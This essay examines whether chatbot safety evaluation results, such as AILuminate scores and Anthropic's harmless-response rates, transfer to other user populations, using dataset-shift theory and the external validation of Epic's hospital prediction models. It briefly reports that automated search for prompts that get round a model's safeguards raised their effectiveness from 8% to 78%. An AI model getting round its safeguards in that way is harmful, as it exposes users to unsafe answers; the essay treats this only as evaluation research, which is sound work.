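# Do AI safety evaluation results hold for other user populations?

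## What a safety test result says, and about which users

A safety evaluation estimates how often, or how badly, an AI system behaves harmfully under stated conditions. Testers send prompts to the system, and people or programs grade the responses. The results then guide decisions about users whom the test may not have represented. Similarly, medical prediction models often perform worse on patients in a new place than on the patients whose records were used to build them. This is a reason to doubt that safety results hold for other groups of users, although chatbots differ from hospital risk scores in ways that limit the comparison.

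Suppose a company tests a chatbot in English, finds that it responds harmfully to fewer than 2% of prompts, and then offers it in Kenya, Japan and the United Arab Emirates. The users, prompts and judges that the test represents are its *source population*. The Kenyan, Japanese and Emirati users are *target populations*, to whom the company wants to apply the result. The result *transfers* to a target population if it is also correct for that population, within a stated margin.

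Real tests come close to this. In an abridged evaluation of its model Claude Opus 4.1 in 2025, Anthropic ran its single-turn safety tests (one prompt, one response) only in English, and 98.76% of the responses were harmless. A newer version of the test, which Anthropic used for Claude Fable 5.1, covers Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. It therefore includes the language of Arabic speakers in the Emirates, but not Japanese or Swahili. Many Kenyans will write to the chatbot in English anyway, but a test also holds things other than language fixed.

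### What the test consists of

*AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety benchmark built by MLCommons, a nonprofit association of companies and academics. The official test set has 12,000 English prompts, 1,000 for each of 12 hazard categories, including violent crime, self-harm and medical advice. The system under test gives one response to each prompt. A written standard defines which responses are violations. For example, a response may describe a violent crime but may not enable, encourage or endorse one. Several language models together judge the responses against this standard, and the system's score is the share of responses that violate it.

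Contractors wrote the prompts as if they came from two kinds of malicious or vulnerable user, one who asks directly and one who knows a little about AI safety and adds a pretext, such as claiming to be a safety researcher. The contractors also had to spread the prompts evenly over the hazards, so one prompt in twelve concerns weapons such as nerve gas or anthrax. The even spread is a sensible way to cover the hazards, but no country's users match this mix. The score is therefore an average over an invented population, and nobody can tell from it how often a Kenyan user will get a harmful answer.

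The responses represent people who send one message and stop. The grading rule represents the multilingual team that wrote it, which, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge, used American English and followed US cultural norms. The jury reflects the opinions of human raters, because MLCommons tuned it on responses that were each labelled by majority vote among three raters.

A response can also pass under the rule and still be harmful in the ordinary sense. On medical, legal, financial and electoral questions, a disclaimer is enough, and raters are told not to check accuracy, so a response with a wrong dose can pass if it also tells the reader to consult a doctor. The paper says its taxonomy was "not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm". Language coverage has widened since that first version. MLCommons now publishes results for English and French, has Chinese and Hindi in development,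 and lists Japanese among the languages in its early research on prompts that combine text and images.

### The harm rate of a population

The quantity that the company in the example would like to know is the harm rate: the share of a population's interactions with the system that are harmful by a stated standard. For a population $p$ it is

$$R_p = \sum_x P_p(x) \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, h_p(x, y)$$

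The input $x$ is everything the system receives before it answers: the user's message and its language, earlier messages, and any standing instructions from the operator. The share of interactions in population $p$ that have this input is $P_p(x)$. The system's behaviour is $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability that it gives response $y$ to input $x$, since a language model can answer the same prompt differently on different occasions. The harm done if response $y$ goes to a user in $p$ who sent $x$ is $h_p(x, y)$. If the standard classifies interactions only as harmful or harmless, $h_p$ is the chance that the interaction counts as harmful. With a graded standard, the same formula gives average harm.

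The inner sum is the risk from one input, and the outer sum averages that risk over the inputs a population sends. In a made-up example, a chatbot gives harmful answers to 10% of questions about medicines and to 0.1% of everything else. If 1% of messages concern medicines, the harm rate is 0.01 × 0.10 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.2%. If people lack doctors and 10% of their messages concern medicines, the same chatbot has a harm rate of about 1.1%. The rate can also change when the questions and answers stay the same. If the first population could buy only stronger tablets, so that 20% of the medicine answers did harm, its rate would rise to about 0.3%.

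If the product is identical everywhere, $\pi$ is fixed, and results can differ between populations only because people send different inputs ($P_p$) or because the same exchange counts as harmful, or causes harm, to a different degree ($h_p$). A difference in language is a difference in inputs, since a request in Swahili is a different $x$ from the same request in English. The same product can therefore answer differently in different languages. An Anthropic study, reported by The Decoder, found that Claude models are most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English.

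The mix of inputs can change a safety result considerably. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several leading models earned "Good" or "Very Good" grades on AILuminate under standard use, but every model tested did worse when prompts deliberately tried to get round its safeguards. In a preliminary study described by Ghosh and colleagues, an automated search raised the effectiveness of such prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps. The standard score therefore does not represent a population with even a few skilled attackers.

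In practice, users in different places often don't get an identical product. Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working with G42, an Emirati AI conglomerate, on a version of ChatGPT for the Emirates' government, tuned to the local dialect and possibly with content restrictions. The public there would still get the global version, adjusted where Emirati law prohibits certain content. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI says local versions may change language or tone but not the substance of the facts, and promises to tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons. A user in Abu Dhabi may therefore be told that something was left out of an answer that a user in Nairobi would get in full.

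Filters and retrained versions of this kind change $\pi$. Stored user data, such as a chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, can also differ by region, but that difference belongs in $x$ because the model receives the stored text along with the message. Where each difference is counted matters little, as long as it is counted. It is a mistake to treat $\pi$ as fixed because the product has the same name in every country.

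All this concerns the true rate. A test with $n$ prompts yields something else,

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} J(x_i, y_i)$$

where $J$ is 1 if the judge marks response $y_i$ to test prompt $x_i$ as harmful and 0 if not. A list of prompts has taken the place of $P_p$, and the judge's verdict has taken the place of $h_p$. Both substitutes can work better in one population than in another (a judge may read Swahili badly, or a translated prompt may sound like nothing a Kenyan would type), and then two measured rates differ although the true ones agree, or the reverse.

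Safety test results can change even when the model stays the same. In its report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a harmless rate of 98.51% on its consumer website. In the later report on Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave the same model 99.54% and attributed such changes to routine updates of the evaluation. The reported rate of harmful responses therefore fell from 1.49% to 0.46%, a much larger change than the published error margins of 0.14 and 0.07 percentage points, which evidently don't include the effect of revising the test.

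In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction between a true quantity and its measurement. They study the attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts that draw a response judged unsafe. They treat a published rate as an estimate of a probability that depends on a distribution of harmful requests, the conditions of the attack, and an ideal criterion of success, which testers can rarely observe and the judge only approximates. In their view, two rates are comparable only if the underlying probabilities are worth comparing and both measurements are valid. They use the same criterion for everybody, whereas the subscript on $h_p$ allows for the possibility that it should vary.

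### Four names for a difference between populations

Research on prediction models uses statistical terms for the ways two populations can differ. The broadest is *dataset shift*, which *Shift Happens* (2021) defines as any change in the joint distribution of inputs $X$ and outcomes $Y$. For example, a commuter who learned in August how long the drive takes will misjudge it in November, probably because several things have changed, perhaps including rain and roadworks.

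*Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) gives more specific definitions, taken from an earlier review by Moreno-Torres and colleagues. Under *covariate shift*, the inputs differ but the relation between input and outcome, $P(Y \mid X)$, stays the same. For example, when customers start to order bigger loaves, a baker's chart of baking times by loaf weight stays correct, though the average baking time goes up.

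Under *label shift*, the frequency of the outcome differs, but the inputs typical of each outcome, $P(X \mid Y)$, stay the same. Flu produces the same cough in January as in July, but more people have flu in January, so a cough in January is more likely to be caused by flu. Under *concept shift*, the relation between input and outcome itself differs, as when someone who orders chips gets fried potatoes in London but crisps in New York.

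To apply these terms to the harm rate, let the input be $x$ and the outcome be whether harm follows. Covariate shift is then a difference in $P_p$ alone. It is the easiest case to handle, because testers who know what the new users ask can reweight the old results, giving each test item the weight it would have in the target population. Concept shift is a change in the risk of a given input. That change must come from $h_p$ if the product is identical, but it may also come from $\pi$ if the new users have a local version.

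Whether a difference between populations is covariate shift or concept shift depends on how much $x$ contains, as an example in MLCommons' *The Performance and Representation Gap* (2026) shows. A user asks whether to give a Chinese colleague a clock as a retirement gift. It would be bad to encourage this, because in Chinese "giving a clock" sounds like a phrase for seeing someone off at a funeral. If the user mentions that the colleague is Chinese, the input contains the relevant fact, and a population that asks more such questions differs by covariate shift. If everyone involved is Chinese and the user doesn't say so, the input is the same as an English office worker's and only the harm differs, which is concept shift. Much of what distinguishes one country's users goes unsaid, so a tester who looks only at prompts will tend to miss it.

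Label shift fits less neatly. It arises when harm depends on something the input does not show. A nurse and a person in crisis may use the same words to ask which medicines are dangerous to combine. In a population with more people in crisis, answering that question is more often dangerous.

A log of prompts is not enough to tell these cases apart. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), a paper on estimating how common each outcome is in a new population, notes that under its assumptions data alone cannot separate label shift from covariate shift. For example, a clinic that records more coughs than last month but has no test results cannot tell whether the increase comes from more flu or more dust. Similarly, a company that sees only what its Kenyan users type cannot tell how much harm the answers do.

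### Three claims about a new population

The claim that a safety result "holds" in Japan can mean that the exact rate, the ranking of systems, or a verdict such as "safe enough" stays the same there. These claims need different evidence, and one can be true while another is false. AILuminate reports a measure for each: the percentage of violating responses, the ratio of that percentage to a reference system's score, and a grade from Poor to Excellent.

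The exact rate is the hardest of the three to transfer. It transfers only if $R_p$ in the target population is within the stated margin of the rate in the source population, and differences in $P_p$ or $h_p$ can move it outside that margin unless they cancel. A figure such as 98.76% harmless, measured on English prompts written by specialists, is unlikely to be right to the decimal for another population, and it probably was never the rate for the developer's own users either.

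A ranking can survive much more. Write $r_1(x)$ and $r_2(x)$ for the risks that two systems attach to the same input. The difference between their harm rates is

$$R_1 - R_2 = \sum_x P_p(x)\,\bigl[r_1(x) - r_2(x)\bigr]$$

If the first system is safer on every input, the bracket is always negative, so no change in the mix of inputs can reverse the order. Some population will always reverse it if each system is safer on some inputs. Anthropic's harmless response rates show this kind of reversal. The company ran its test once through the programming interface without a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model), and once with a system prompt, as on its consumer website, claude.ai.

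| Model | Programming interface, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |

Fable 5.1 comes last in one column and shares first place in the other, for claude.ai. The settings differed in another way, since some of the older models ran with extended reasoning switched off in the first. Still, a customer who used the claude.ai column to choose a model for its own app could end up with the weakest of the four.

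A verdict compares the rate with a limit, so whether it holds for the target population depends partly on how far the source rate is from that limit. If the limit is 1% and the source rate is 0.05%, the rate can be ten times as high in the target population without changing the verdict. A slightly higher rate is enough to change it if the source rate is 0.9%. Chouldechova and colleagues would call the verdict an evaluative claim, which needs both a defensible idea of safety and a sound inference from the sample to the population.

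An AILuminate grade can also stay the same when a system gives users more violating responses. Every grade except Excellent, which requires at most 0.1% violating responses, depends on the ratio of the system's score to a reference system's. Good, for example, means between half and one and a half times the reference score. Suppose MLCommons ran the test in Swahili and every system, including the reference, gave twice as many violating responses as in English. The ratios would not change, so a system graded Good in English would also be graded Good in Swahili.

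The acceptable rate of unsafe responses may also have to change with the users. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government testing bodies, compared systems in ten languages, including Japanese and Swahili, and warned readers not to take the results as a sign that any system is unsafe or fit for release. Deciding that requires knowing who will use the product and what they can tolerate. Ghosh and colleagues let testers leave out sexual content where an application permits it, but note that the same content would be unacceptable in a product for children. Even if a system's rate of unsafe responses were the same for twelve-year-olds as for office workers, it might not be low enough for the twelve-year-olds.

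## How hospital prediction models perform on new patients

Medical researchers use external validation to check whether a prediction model transfers. They test the finished model on data from places or people that its developers did not use. On average, models perform worse in these tests than their developers reported. The drop ranges from almost nothing to nearly all of a model's predictive ability, and some of it has little to do with the new patients.

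### Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, an American company, makes the patient-record software that many hospitals use and offers prediction models that run inside it. One predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors have to treat quickly. The model gives each patient a score between 0 and 100 every 15 minutes, and staff receive an alert when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

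Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a random patient who develops sepsis above a random patient who doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 from three sites. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled the outside studies, which covered 11 sites and more than 900,000 patients, and found an AUROC of 0.65. The AUROCs at individual sites ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, all below Epic's reported range.

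Nine of those sites were hospitals in a single network. The two where sepsis was most common, at about 12% of patients, had the lowest AUROCs (0.54 and 0.56), and the two where it was rarest, at 4% to 5%, had the highest (both 0.72). Hospitals with more sepsis probably have sicker patients in general, and patients with sepsis are harder to distinguish from others who are very sick.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suspect that Epic's figures differ from everyone else's partly because the model used antibiotic orders as predictors. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the order helps the model predict something the staff know. When doctors place the order also depends on local habit, which makes it a poor predictor to use across hospitals. Another proposed reason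 is that Epic compared the scores with nonclinical labels for sepsis. Outside researchers who count cases by clinical criteria can get a different result even for the same patients.

Patel and colleagues add overfitting (fitting the model to chance patterns in the data used to build it), differences between patients, changes over time, and different alert thresholds. The thresholds can't have directly lowered the AUROC, because AUROC doesn't depend on any threshold.

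Wong and colleagues ran the first version silently alongside its successor at four health systems. Its AUROC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84, so at one of them it did as well as Epic had said.

### Why a ranking can transfer when a threshold does not

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, with a different algorithm and an option for hospitals to tune the model on their own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using it. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters (emergency visits and hospital stays) at four US health systems, each of which had tuned the model before switching it on. To compare the sites fairly, they found the cutoff score that would catch 60% of sepsis cases at each one.

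| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Score that catches 60% of cases | Patients without sepsis who trigger no alert | Alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 0.90 | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 1.8% | 0.92 | 35 | 96% | 20% |

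The developer's AUROC claim held up well. One site was just below the reported range, one was within it and two were above it. But at a threshold of 25, which Epic recommends as a starting point, the model would catch fewer than 60% of cases in Michigan and a larger share at the other three sites. Local tuning evidently did not make a given score mean the same thing at every site.

The two results are compatible because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose every patient at one hospital scores 15 points lower than a similar patient elsewhere, perhaps because the staff run fewer blood tests. The patients' order stays the same, so the AUROC does too. But a threshold of 25 flags only patients who would have scored 40 or more elsewhere.

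Another Epic tool estimates the risk that a patient will soon die. Patel and colleagues cite two studies that used it with the same threshold of 45. Among patients with metastatic cancer, it flagged 63% of those who died, but among adults over 65 in the general population, it flagged only 23%. Its AUROC was higher in the second group (0.82 against 0.73), so it ranked these people by risk more accurately but still missed most of the deaths.

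### How the frequency of a condition changes the alerts

Even if a threshold catches the same share of cases in a new hospital, the share of alerts that are correct can change. Let $s$ be the sensitivity (the share of sepsis cases that trigger an alert), $c$ the specificity (the share of other patients who trigger none) and $q$ the share of patients with sepsis. Then

$$\text{share of alerts that are correct} = \frac{s\,q}{s\,q + (1-c)(1-q)}$$

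At Michigan, the model's sensitivity $s$ was 0.60, its specificity $c$ was 0.83, and the prevalence of sepsis $q$ was 4.1%. Out of 10,000 patients, 410 have sepsis, and 246 of them trigger an alert. Another 1,630 alerts are false, because 17% of the 9,590 patients without sepsis also trigger one. About 13% of all alerts are correct. Suppose another hospital uses the same model, and only 1.8% of its patients have sepsis, but patients with and without sepsis look the same there as in Michigan. This is called label shift. Per 10,000 patients, the model catches 108 cases and raises 1,669 false alerts, so about 6% of alerts are correct. Its AUROC is the same, but nurses answer about 16 alerts to find one case, compared with about 8 at Michigan.

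Some observed differences between studies fit this arithmetic. Two University of Michigan studies used the same threshold for version 1 and found nearly the same AUROC, but 12% of alerts were correct in the first and 8% in the second. Sepsis was rarer in the second study (4.9% against 6.6%), which would by itself lower the share of correct alerts from 12% to about 9%.

This calculation can be well off, though. MetroHealth has the same 1.8% as the example, but 20% of its alerts were correct rather than the calculated 6%. The calculation wrongly assumed that patients without sepsis look the same at both places. At MetroHealth most of them stayed for only a few hours, and the model scored a typical patient 11 times, compared with 93 times in Michigan. A patient who is scored more often has many more chances to trigger a false alert.

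Performance can also differ between patient groups within one hospital system. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 without local tuning on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston. Alerts were correct 14% of the time for patients over 69 and 23% of the time for those under 34, because the model raised an alert for about a third of the older patients without sepsis and fewer than 1% of the younger ones. Sepsis was ten times as common in the older group (7.0% against 0.7%), which on its own would have made their alerts correct far more often. The model did catch more of the sepsis cases in the older group (67% against 35%). Its overall AUROC was 0.86, about what the tuned versions achieved elsewhere.

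Tuttle and colleagues also show how much the result depends on the counting method. The 0.86 comes from the usual method, which gives each stay one score. For a patient with sepsis, that is the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for anyone else it is the highest score of the whole stay. They then took the model's recent scores hour by hour and asked whether sepsis followed within eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse on the ward wants to know. With the same model and hospitals, the AUROC fell to 0.62 and the share of correct alerts fell from 14.5% to 4%. That drop in AUROC is larger than the gap between Epic's claims for version 1 and the pooled outside result. Wong and colleagues also got lower figures when they counted individual predictions, although the drop was smaller (0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours). A developer's figure and an outsider's are therefore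 comparable only if both use the same counting method.

### How common the losses are

The sepsis model is the best-known failure among Epic's tools, but it isn't typical of them. Patel and colleagues pooled outside tests for five:

| Epic model | What it predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Pooled outside AUROC | Range across outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration index | Intensive care or death on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.63–0.85 |
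| Sepsis, version 1 | Sepsis | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 0.54–0.72 |
| Unplanned readmission | Return to hospital within 30 days | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.51–0.76 |
| End-of-life care index | Death | 0.89 | 0.76 | 0.71–0.82 |
| Patient no-show | Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.58–0.65 |

The deterioration index's performance barely dropped on average across 15 groups of patients. But results ranged from 0.63 to 0.85, so the average is a poor guide to performance at any single hospital. Actual performance may also be slightly worse than the table shows, because researchers are less likely to publish disappointing results.

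The readmission model's performance fell much more when the kind of patient changed than when the country did. At a hospital in Lucerne, Switzerland, it had an AUROC of 0.69, only slightly below the American results for ordinary inpatients. At Duke University, it scored 0.72 to 0.76 on ordinary inpatients but 0.51, no better than guessing, on patients who were getting intravenous antibiotics at home. The end-of-life index shows something similar. Two of its three outside tests were on cancer patients, and these gave the two lowest results. A model that has learned to tell ill patients from healthy ones has few differences to use when everyone in a group is seriously ill.

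Programs that diagnose psychiatric disorders from brain images seem to be less accurate when tested on people from a different country than the one they were trained in. *Sampling inequalities affect generalization of neuroimaging-based diagnostic classifiers in psychiatry* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 476 studies of such programs. Average accuracy was 82.7% when the training and test samples came from the same country and 72.8% when they came from different countries. Chen and colleagues describe the same-country samples as independent, but they also report an average of 72.7% for all tests on independent samples. That is lower than either figure, so some of the same-country tests were probably less independent than described. The two averages also come from different programs, and no single program was tested both in its own country and abroad, so the ten-point gap may exaggerate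 the effect of changing country. Only 16% of the programs had been tested on an independent sample, and none had been trained on people in Africa.

Larger and newer models have the same problem. *Foundation models* for health records, which developers train on large collections of them and then adapt to many tasks, routinely lose a lot of performance when used at a different institution, according to *Cohort-Anchored Foundation Models for Electronic Health Records* (2026).

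### Which kind of shift causes the losses

A model can do worse in a new place because the people are different (covariate shift) or because similar people have different outcomes there (concept shift). Reweighting can correct only for the first. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) presents a way to divide a drop in performance between the two causes. In its example, a model was trained in West Virginia to predict from census answers whether a person has a job. It was right 70% of the time there and 61% in Maryland.

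Let $r_W(x)$ be the model's error rate for people with census answers $x$ in West Virginia, and $r_M(x)$ its error rate for people with the same answers in Maryland. The two can only be compared for kinds of people who live in both states. The method therefore constructs a shared population $S$, which gives most weight to the kinds of people that are common in both. With $E_W$, $E_M$ and $E_S$ for averages over the people of West Virginia, Maryland and the shared population, the rise in the error rate is

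$$E_M[r_M] - E_W[r_W] = \bigl(E_S[r_W] - E_W[r_W]\bigr) + E_S[r_M - r_W] + \bigl(E_M[r_M] - E_S[r_M]\bigr)$$

The left-hand and right-hand brackets both measure covariate shift. The left-hand one is large if Maryland has more of the people the model already predicted poorly in West Virginia, and the right-hand one is large if Maryland has people who are rare in West Virginia and the model predicts them poorly. The middle term measures concept shift, where the mix of people stays fixed and only their chances of having a job change. To find the shared population, the method trains a second program to predict which state a person comes from, and gives more weight to people whose state it can't predict.

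In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) applied this method to census and traffic data. They looked at 169 pairs of places or years in which a model lost more than 8 percentage points of accuracy, and concept shift explained most of the loss in at least 80% of them. For example, when they moved an income model from California to Puerto Rico, accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and concept shift accounted for 89% of that. A public health insurance model moved from 2010 data to 2017 data lost 6.4 points, and concept shift accounted for only 13% of that. The 80% figure covers only losses above 8 points, so covariate shift may still cause many of the smaller ones.

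They attribute this to missing variables. The same education and occupation lead to a different income in Puerto Rico because of economic conditions that the census form doesn't record. Hospital data have similar gaps. *Robustifying and Selecting Cohort-Appropriate Prognostic Models under Distributional Shifts* (2026) lists standards of care, the intensity of follow-up and unmeasured biological factors as possible sources of concept shift between medical centres.

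Liu and colleagues also compared how 22 algorithms performed before and after a change in population. They created an artificial covariate shift by training on mostly young Californians and testing on mostly older ones. Accuracy on the younger group explained 84% of the variation between models in accuracy on the older group. When models were moved from California to Puerto Rico, accuracy in the first location explained only 19% of the variation in the second, and for traffic accident models moved from California to Oregon, only 4%. The earlier argument that a ranking of two chatbots can survive a new mix of inputs depends on the risk of each input staying the same. These results suggest that the ranking may not hold if those risks change.

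The evidence on hospitals themselves is thinner, and some of it suggests the opposite. In *Rethinking external validation for the target population*, Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and colleagues (2026) used a Dutch national registry to study models that predict death after a heart valve procedure. They trained a neural network to compress and rebuild the records of the original patients. The network rebuilds unfamiliar records badly, so its error measures how unusual a new patient is. In several cases, a model that looked poor at a new site did as well as before on some groups of patients once the researchers accounted for differences between patients, which suggests covariate shift. In other cases, the overall result looked acceptable despite a serious weakness in one group.

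Liu and colleagues expect less concept shift in language and vision than in tables, because the words or pixels usually contain most of what a program needs to predict the label. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) takes the same view of vision, where people label images consistently. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) includes a small test of this idea on a language model that classifies internet comments as toxic or not. The model's accuracy was 1.3% lower on comments that mention women, and the statistical tests found evidence of covariate shift but none of concept shift.

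Chatbot safety results may also face the harder kind of shift. The toxicity labels for both groups of comments came from one dataset, so the test could not detect whether populations disagree about what is toxic. The argument about words applies to labels that people assign by reading the text, but not to harm that depends on something the user left out, such as the nationality of the colleague who will be given a clock.

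All these attributions also depend on which variables were recorded. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) offers its own measures of each kind of shift, but states that they cannot provide direct evidence of what caused a loss of performance.

### What separates the successes from the failures

Models seem to keep their accuracy when they rely on a few informative predictors, each site measures those predictors the same way, and the outcome has one clear definition. Psychiatry is the best field for comparison because several groups have tried to predict similar things, with different results.

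*Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud, Hawrilenko and colleagues, 2024) reports the starkest failure. Its models used 217 variables to predict which of 1,513 patients in five international trials of schizophrenia drugs would be in remission after four weeks. They were scored on balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, where guessing gives 0.50. The models averaged 0.72 on the patients used to build them, 0.60 on patients held back from the same trial, and 0.54 on patients from the other trials. Only 3 of the 20 pairings of a training trial with a different test trial beat chance. More varied training data did not help, since models built on four trials and tested on the fifth also scored 0.54.

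Most of the drop from 0.72 to 0.54 happened before the population changed. The models lost 0.12 on new patients from the same trial, because of overfitting, and another 0.06 on patients from another trial, though by then their scores had little room left to fall. Comparing only the first and last scores would make the change of population seem responsible for the whole drop.

The trials were alike in many ways, including their symptom scale and four-week follow-up, so measuring outcomes the same way is not enough to make a model predict well in a new trial. Chekroud and colleagues suggest that the patients may have differed too much between trials, that the trials may have missed the information that matters, such as social circumstances, or that outcomes depend on the setting. Recruitment procedures, for example, are the same for everyone in a trial, so a model built on one trial has no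 data on how they affect outcomes.

Later work suggests that the number of variables was part of the problem. *Predicting Remission in Schizophrenia Using Machine Learning* reports predictions that held for new patients, using a training set of only 384 people and 33 informative predictors. When many uninformative predictors were added, the predictions no longer held, even with 1,414 people in the training set. Extra predictors often make a model look better on the data used to build it but perform worse on other people. In *Ensuring generalizability and clinical utility in mental health care applications*, models of remission built on patients with long-standing schizophrenia worked almost as well on patients in a first episode of psychosis, and vice versa. Their balanced accuracy was 62% to 69% in the group they were built on and 64% to 66% in the other group, and a version with only eight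 or nine variables did about as well. These accuracies are modest but above chance, and they held across a change of population that sounds larger than some of Chekroud's.

A model's accuracy on new patients also depends on which outcome it predicts. Nunez, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Replication of machine learning methods to predict treatment outcome with antidepressant medications*, trained models on a large American trial of antidepressants and tested them on 180 patients in a Canadian one. With the same patients and questionnaire, the best balanced accuracy was 77% for remission (a symptom score of five or less at the end) and 65% for response (a score at least halved). Remission is probably easier to predict because people who start with milder symptoms need less improvement to reach it, which is true in both countries.

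This may also help explain why Epic's deterioration index transferred and its sepsis model did not. Every hospital records a death or a move to intensive care in much the same way, but whether a patient counts as having sepsis depends partly on which cultures and antibiotics the doctors ordered.

*Predicting Undesired Treatment Outcomes With Machine Learning in Mental Health Care* (Van Mens, Lokkerbol and colleagues, 2023) reports the clearest success. The study used 6,452 treatment records from three Dutch mental health organisations to build a separate model at each, predicting which patients would not improve, and then tested every model at all three. The AUROC was between 0.77 and 0.80 both at the organisation where a model was built and at the other two. The patients differed noticeably in diagnosis, severity and employment. But all three organisations used the same questionnaire, definition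 of improvement and data collection protocol, and the strongest predictor in each model was how much the patient had improved since the start of treatment.

In this study, even the threshold transferred to the other organisations. The first organisation's model caught 78% of its own patients who would not improve, and 76% and 78% of those at the other two. The share of its warnings that were correct fell from 57% to 52% and 50%. But the researchers had to exclude about four in five patients, who lacked a questionnaire from the beginning, middle or end of treatment. The excluded patients were similar to the rest in age, sex, diagnosis and initial severity. Nobody knows whether the models would have worked as well on them, because without the questionnaires the researchers had neither a full set of predictors nor an outcome to check.

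## When different users ask for different things

If two populations differ only in what people ask, testers can correct for the difference by reweighting the results, but they need to know how common each kind of request is in both populations. Anthropic and OpenAI now publish a good deal about how people use their chatbots, but this material is mainly for economists and barely covers the requests that matter most for safety.

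### How much the mix of requests varies

For the January edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) had Claude classify a million conversations from one week in November 2025. Worldwide, 46% were for work, 19% for coursework and 35% for personal matters. The share for coursework was higher in poorer countries, and highest in Indonesia. The share for personal matters was higher in richer countries. Anthropic's explanation is that early users in poorer countries tend to be students and technical workers, and casual users come later.

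AI use in one country can differ greatly from the global average, as it does in India. Anthropic's *Economic Index* of September 2025 reports that coding made up over half of Claude use there, compared with about a third worldwide. OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) reports that people aged 18 to 24 send just under half of Indian messages, compared with about a third worldwide. Indian users ask about coding at nearly three times the global median rate, and about education at nearly twice. Yet the share of messages about work is similar (about 35% in India and 30% worldwide), so a tester who looked only at that figure would miss these differences.

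The mix of requests also changes over time within a population. In the June edition of its index, Anthropic (2026) found that personal use rises from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, when users turn from business letters and slides to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice. A test that used only weekday conversations would give these topics too little weight. Personal use of Claude also rose from 35% to 42% between November 2025 and February 2026, partly because a Super Bowl advertising campaign brought in casual users, as the marketing news site PPC Land reported.

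These categories affect which harms matter, though none of them is itself a kind of harm. For example, insecure code is a bigger problem among users who mostly program, and bad medical advice among those who mostly ask personal questions.

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% contain possible signs of psychosis or mania. The shares of users are larger. About 0.15% of users have a conversation with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be 1.2 million people out of 800 million.

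These figures are worldwide, and OpenAI's regular usage data can't provide them for each country. According to OpenAI's documentation, the first version of that dataset samples 100,000 messages a month from adults, sorts them into seven broad topics and adds random noise to protect privacy. A message about suicide could end up under "self-expression" with greetings and role play, or under "practical guidance" with tutoring. At a rate of 0.05%, the monthly sample would contain about 50 messages with signs of suicidal thoughts, and a country with 2% of the traffic would contribute about one.

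A larger sample would be of limited help, because false alarms can outnumber real cases, as they did among the sepsis alerts. Suppose a program flags 90% of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts and wrongly flags 0.1% of all others. In a million messages, of which 500 have such signs, it correctly flags 450 and wrongly flags about 1,000. In a population where twice as many messages have such signs, it correctly flags 900 and again wrongly flags about 1,000, so the total number of flagged messages rises by only 31%. If the program wrongly flags more messages in the second population's language, the total can rise even when such signs are equally common in both populations. OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can change its estimates significantly.

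### Reweighting a test result

Suppose nonetheless that a tester knows the mix of requests in both populations. Each test prompt $x$ then gets the weight

$$w(x) = \frac{P_{\text{target}}(x)}{P_{\text{source}}(x)}$$

so that a kind of request that is four times as common in the target population counts four times. The estimated harm rate for the target population is the weighted mean of the judge's verdicts,

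$$\hat R_{\text{target}} = \frac{\sum_i w(x_i)\, J(x_i, y_i)}{\sum_i w(x_i)}$$

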